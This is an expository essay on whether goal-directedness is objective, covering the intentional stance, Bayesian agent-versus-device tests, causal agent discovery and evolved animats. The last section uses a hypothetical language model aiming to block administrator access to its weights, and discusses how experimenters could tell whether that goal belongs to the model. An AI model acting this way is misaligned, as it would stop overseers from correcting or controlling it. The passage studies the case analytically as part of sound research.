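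Social insect colonies also resemble slime moulds in containing rivals. In 2008 William Hughes and Jacobus Boomsma reported that in colonies of a leafcutter ant, where the queen mates with several males, the daughters of some fathers became queens more often than their numbers would predict. These fathers' genes gain much as a cheating slime mould strain does when it fills the spores. A leafcutter colony may therefore cooperate in collecting leaves while in conflict over which larvae become queens. Social insects also limit conflict. Worker honeybees, for example, eat eggs laid by other workers, which leaves most of the reproduction to the queen.

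## Simulated agents and devices: whether the verdict depends on the observer

We can say that a slime mould slug is heading for the light, or describe only how its cells push against each other. If both descriptions are accurate, perhaps the slug has a goal only for observers who choose to see it that way. Several researchers have explored this idea with small simulated creatures, whose inner workings can be inspected completely.

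### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought we can predict what something will do from different "stances". From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how it is made. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. To predict a chess computer's next move from the physical stance, we would have to follow the current through its circuits. From the intentional stance, we assume it wants to win, so we look for a good move.

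Dennett set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it is rational. We don't first have to find out whether it really has beliefs.

This seems to make goals depend on how clever we are, since a better physicist would have less use for the intentional stance. *The intentional stance* gives Dennett's example of Martians who can predict the stock market's closing figure days ahead by tracking particles, without needing to think of anyone as wanting anything. Dennett held that they would still be missing something. A broker can order the same shares by phone or by letter, and the effect on the market is the same even though the particles move quite differently. The Martians could predict both orders without seeing what they had in common.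 So Dennett considered beliefs objective, but thought we can detect them only by using the intentional stance and seeing how well it works.

The stance also works for a thermostat, which we can describe as wanting the room to be at 20 °C. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition, that talk of goals must unify behaviour that a description of the mechanism would leave separate. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and these may have nothing in common physiologically. A simple thermostat turns on the heater by the same mechanism every time, so mentioning a goal unifies nothing further. Bennett's condition may be too strict, because much of *E. coli*'s search for food also depends on one internal signal, yet the search is persistent and plastic to some degree.

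### Three reasons to suspect projection

Okasha gives three reasons for suspecting that people project goals onto living things. First, biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed". Second, the processes philosophers call goal-directed are so varied that understanding one, such as how a salamander regrows a leg, may tell us nothing about another, such as how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have found that people tend, from an early age, to see intentions and purposes where there are none.

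The psychological evidence explains how we could be wrong about goals, but it doesn't show that we always are. Seeing faces in clouds, for example, gives us no reason to doubt that people have faces. The variety of the processes we call goal-directed is a better reason for doubt, but Fulda pointed out that things made of different materials can share a property. Honey and water are both viscous, though they consist of different molecules.

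The ethologist David McFarland held that even our belief in our own goals is a delusion produced by natural selection. Okasha thinks McFarland held this view because he did not believe in mental representations. The devaluation experiments with rats make that disbelief hard to accept.

Even a description that we project onto animals can be useful, and it can fit some animals better than others. Biologists sometimes say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha thinks that the bee doesn't want this, but that such descriptions capture a real pattern, the unity of purpose that most organisms have. They fit less well where that unity partly breaks down, as in the fruit fly with the sperm-killing X chromosome.

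### Turning the stance into a calculation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate how well the intentional stance fits. They call something a device if we describe it by a rule that links what it senses to what it does. They call it an agent if we describe it by a goal and assume that it usually takes the best available step towards that goal. The calculation goes like this:

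1. The observer lists possible devices and possible agents, and gives each a starting weight.
2. For each one, the observer works out how probable the observed path would be.
3. The observer takes the weighted average for the agents, *A*, and for the devices, *D*.
4. If agents and devices were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the thing is an agent:

*P*(agent | path) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

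Suppose an object makes ten moves across a grid and ends at a balloon. To use invented figures, its exact path has an average probability of 0.006 if it is one of the listed agents and 0.002 if it is one of the listed devices. The probability that it is an agent is then 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.002) = 0.75.

A more sceptical observer might start by assuming that only one object in ten is an agent. For this observer, the probability is

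(0.1 × 0.006) / (0.1 × 0.006 + 0.9 × 0.002) = 0.25

The two observers have seen the same path and reached opposite conclusions, but more evidence would bring them closer to agreement. After five independent journeys like this one, the first observer's probability would be 0.996 and the sceptic's 0.964. However, more journeys would not settle a disagreement about which agents and devices to list.

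Something can work as a device and still be easier to describe as an agent. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, can play well without looking ahead. A full description of how it responds to each position would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

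### Circles, balloons and a change of mind

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices responded only to their own last move and to what was directly in front of them. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules for a device. Agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both agents and devices could make occasional mistakes.

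The published likelihoods work out to these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

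The roundabout journey is, surprisingly, better evidence of a goal than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. A fairly simple device could also have produced the direct path. The random path fits neither the agent nor the device description well, but the method must divide the probability between them.

In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned and went to the green one. If the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the odds became about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. Both calculations used the same path and the same list of balloons. The second assumption is better, because people do change their minds and the path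 is far more probable under it.

When the triangle turned each time it met a wall, it was classified as a device. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to see that as what the triangle wanted. Including that goal would have shifted the result towards an agent. Similarly, running in circles is pointless for something that wants a balloon but makes sense for a sentry.

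The observer also has to decide how much a complicated description should count against a hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues consider giving shorter computer programs more weight. But a program for a device could contain a goal and a method of planning, so describing the thing as an agent could save no more than the length of the planning method. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This favours agents too much, because the calculation does not penalise them for planning, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Dennett's Martians, who can calculate anything quickly, would have little reason to care about running time. The probability that something is an agent therefore depends partly on the observer's limits, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

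### When actions have different effects

A path records what something did, but not what it would have done if its actions had produced different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would have adapted its behaviour in that case. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

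Their main example is a simulated mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If it switches to choosing left, it is adapting to what its choices lead to. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips in the direction opposite to the one it chose.

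A further experiment can distinguish the mouse's goal from a means to it. The experimenter makes the cheese arrive wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese.

The test is as demanding as Dickinson's similar requirement that an action should depend on whether it causes the outcome. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, they say that when a program learns from rewards, the training process adapts to new circumstances but the finished program generally does not.

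Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They may be right about where the goal comes from but, as with the guard dog, that does not show what has the goal. Their test seems to detect the ability to learn new means to an end, and a torpedo can correct its course towards a ship without this ability.

### One program, two agents

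The test is more useful for deciding how many agents there are in a single program. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a common design for learning from rewards, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. The training gives the two parts different things to maximise:

- For the actor, it is *Y* = *Q*(*A*), the critic's prediction for the chosen action *A*.
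- For the critic, it is *W* = −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the reward that actually follows. This is highest, at 0, when the prediction is exactly right.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the critic predicts a reward of 5 for pressing the left button and 2 for pressing the right one. The actor presses the left button. An experimenter then reduces that button's reward to 1. The critic's score falls to −(1 − 5)² = −16, and further training brings its prediction down towards 1. Once the prediction is below 2, the actor switches to the right button. But if the experimenter keeps the critic's predictions from changing, the actor keeps pressing the left button, however small the reward.

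The critic therefore adapts to what the buttons do, while the actor adapts only to the critic. By the causal test they are two agents, an actor that seeks a high prediction and a critic that seeks an accurate one. But if we leave out the critic and describe only the action, its effects and the reward, the whole program is one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions and treat the second as a less detailed version of the first.

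They reject a third description, in which the critic is the only agent, because it would imply that the program is not trying to influence the reward, when it clearly is. Some answers are therefore wrong, even though the number of agents depends on how much detail we include, much as the source of a ship's direction depended on whether we chose the captain or the whole vessel.

Leaving something out of the description can also change the apparent goal. If the description includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure identifies a certain position as the goal.

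The procedure has trouble telling apart agents that share a goal. It groups decisions by the goal they serve, so it counts a person and a robot helper as one agent when both aim at what the person wants. Kenton and colleagues, who describe this case, regard the result as a mistake. Two people carrying a piano upstairs are separate agents even if they have exactly the same goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result also depends on how someone draws the model. Kenton and colleagues represent the mouse's decision rule and the rule for placing the cheese as separate variables. If we draw essentially the same situation without these variables, their procedure finds no agent. This criticism of the formal procedure is fair, but it applies less to the experiment behind it, because the mouse adapts or fails to adapt when someone moves the cheese, whichever diagram we draw.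 The paper instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which depends on how well we can predict a choice by assuming that it serves a particular goal.

### Two creatures with the same score

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) argues that we cannot infer agency from behaviour that merely looks goal-directed. The paper uses a simulation in which blocks fall one at a time and a creature moves left or right below them. The creature scores by catching blocks one unit wide and avoiding blocks three units wide. Its brain has at most two sensors, four hidden elements and two motors, each either on or off. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced creatures that never made a mistake.

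In six of the 13, the brain contained elements that fed back to each other. In others, signals passed only one way, from the sensors towards the motors. Albantakis compares one creature of each kind using integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness. Its measure, *Φ*, is roughly how much information a system loses about its own causes and effects when we divide it into parts. A one-way network has a *Φ* of 0, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. Albantakis calls it a cascade of switches and considers any boundary around it arbitrary. Where the hidden elements affect each other, *Φ* is above 0 and the system has a causal boundary of its own.

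It would follow that a creature can act as if it had a goal even though, from its own point of view, there is no single thing that could have one. Albantakis argues that looking for representations inside the creature would not help, because an observer has to choose which features of the world to look for.

The causal boundary, though, surrounds only the two hidden elements. It leaves out the sensors, which nothing inside the brain affects, and the motors, which affect nothing inside the brain. The hidden elements cannot catch a block by themselves, so if the creature has the goal of catching small blocks, that goal seems to belong to something larger than the integrated part.

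The measure also leaves out a feedback loop that runs through each creature's environment. When a creature moves, its position under the block changes, which affects what its sensors detect next. A homing torpedo's feedback loop likewise runs through the sea. A brain with only one-way connections can therefore be part of a negative feedback loop.

Albantakis does not claim that the integrated creature has goals, because it is still far too simple and integration is only one requirement for goals that mean something to the creature itself. Nahas similarly complains that nothing matters to a torpedo. On a harder task, in which creatures had to catch blocks of widths 3 and 6 and avoid those of widths 4 and 5, evolution produced more integrated brains. But in theory a one-way network with enough elements and time could do any task, so nobody could tell from success alone which kind of brain a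 creature had.

### Which goal does a language model have?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither a model's behaviour nor its internal states would settle whether it had the goal of blocking administrator access to its weights.

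Behaviour often fits several goals, as it did for the cat at the mousehole. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be trying to get that particular piece, get any cheese, relieve its hunger, or keep the cheese from another mouse. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can always describe the goal more finely. They are right, but this need not make the coarser claims subjective, because a biologist can establish that a mouse wants food and not company without knowing which cheese it prefers.

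They also discuss how hard it is to separate goals from abilities. If there is no cheese in the grid, no route leads to it, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches hard. For language models, they describe a partial remedy that Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2025, which is to measure a model's abilities separately, work out the best it could do with them on a larger task, and compare this with what it actually does.

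Looking inside the model brings other difficulties. Two systems can have the same goal but work in completely different ways. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For instance, a mouse that has learned to look for yellow things might find cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its raw weights, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

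The experiment is weak evidence that internal states leave the goal open. Many different sets of weights can do the same job, so there may be no fixed place to look for the task. But the weights determine how a network responds, and anyone who ran the networks on some new points could probably tell which task each had learned. The experiment therefore shows that this method could not read the task from the weights, not that the weights don't contain it. Sorting points is also a doubtful example of a goal, since the network doesn't correct anything or try again.

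Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well an observer's model fits a system. But the observer does not decide how well a given model fits. Two people who list the same agents and devices, and give them the same weights, must get the same odds for the circling triangle. If their odds differ, they can find the assumption responsible and test whether that assumption helps to predict the next path.

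With language models, it is also unclear which system to test. A model carrying out a long task usually runs inside another program, which keeps the instructions and notes, passes the model's commands to other software, and returns the results as text. An experimenter could apply the causal test by changing what one of the commands does. The model might then choose a different command after reading the results, even though its weights stayed the same. If the surrounding program stopped returning the results, the model could not detect the change, so the system that adapts would be the model and the program together.

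The experimenter could also replace one component at a time. If new instructions changed what the system pursued, and a different model with the old instructions pursued the same thing as before, the instructions would be acting like the dial on a thermostat, and the goal would belong to the whole running system. But if the model tried to block administrator access under many different instructions and in several surrounding programs, and other models in the same programs did not, it would be more reasonable to attribute that goal to the model.
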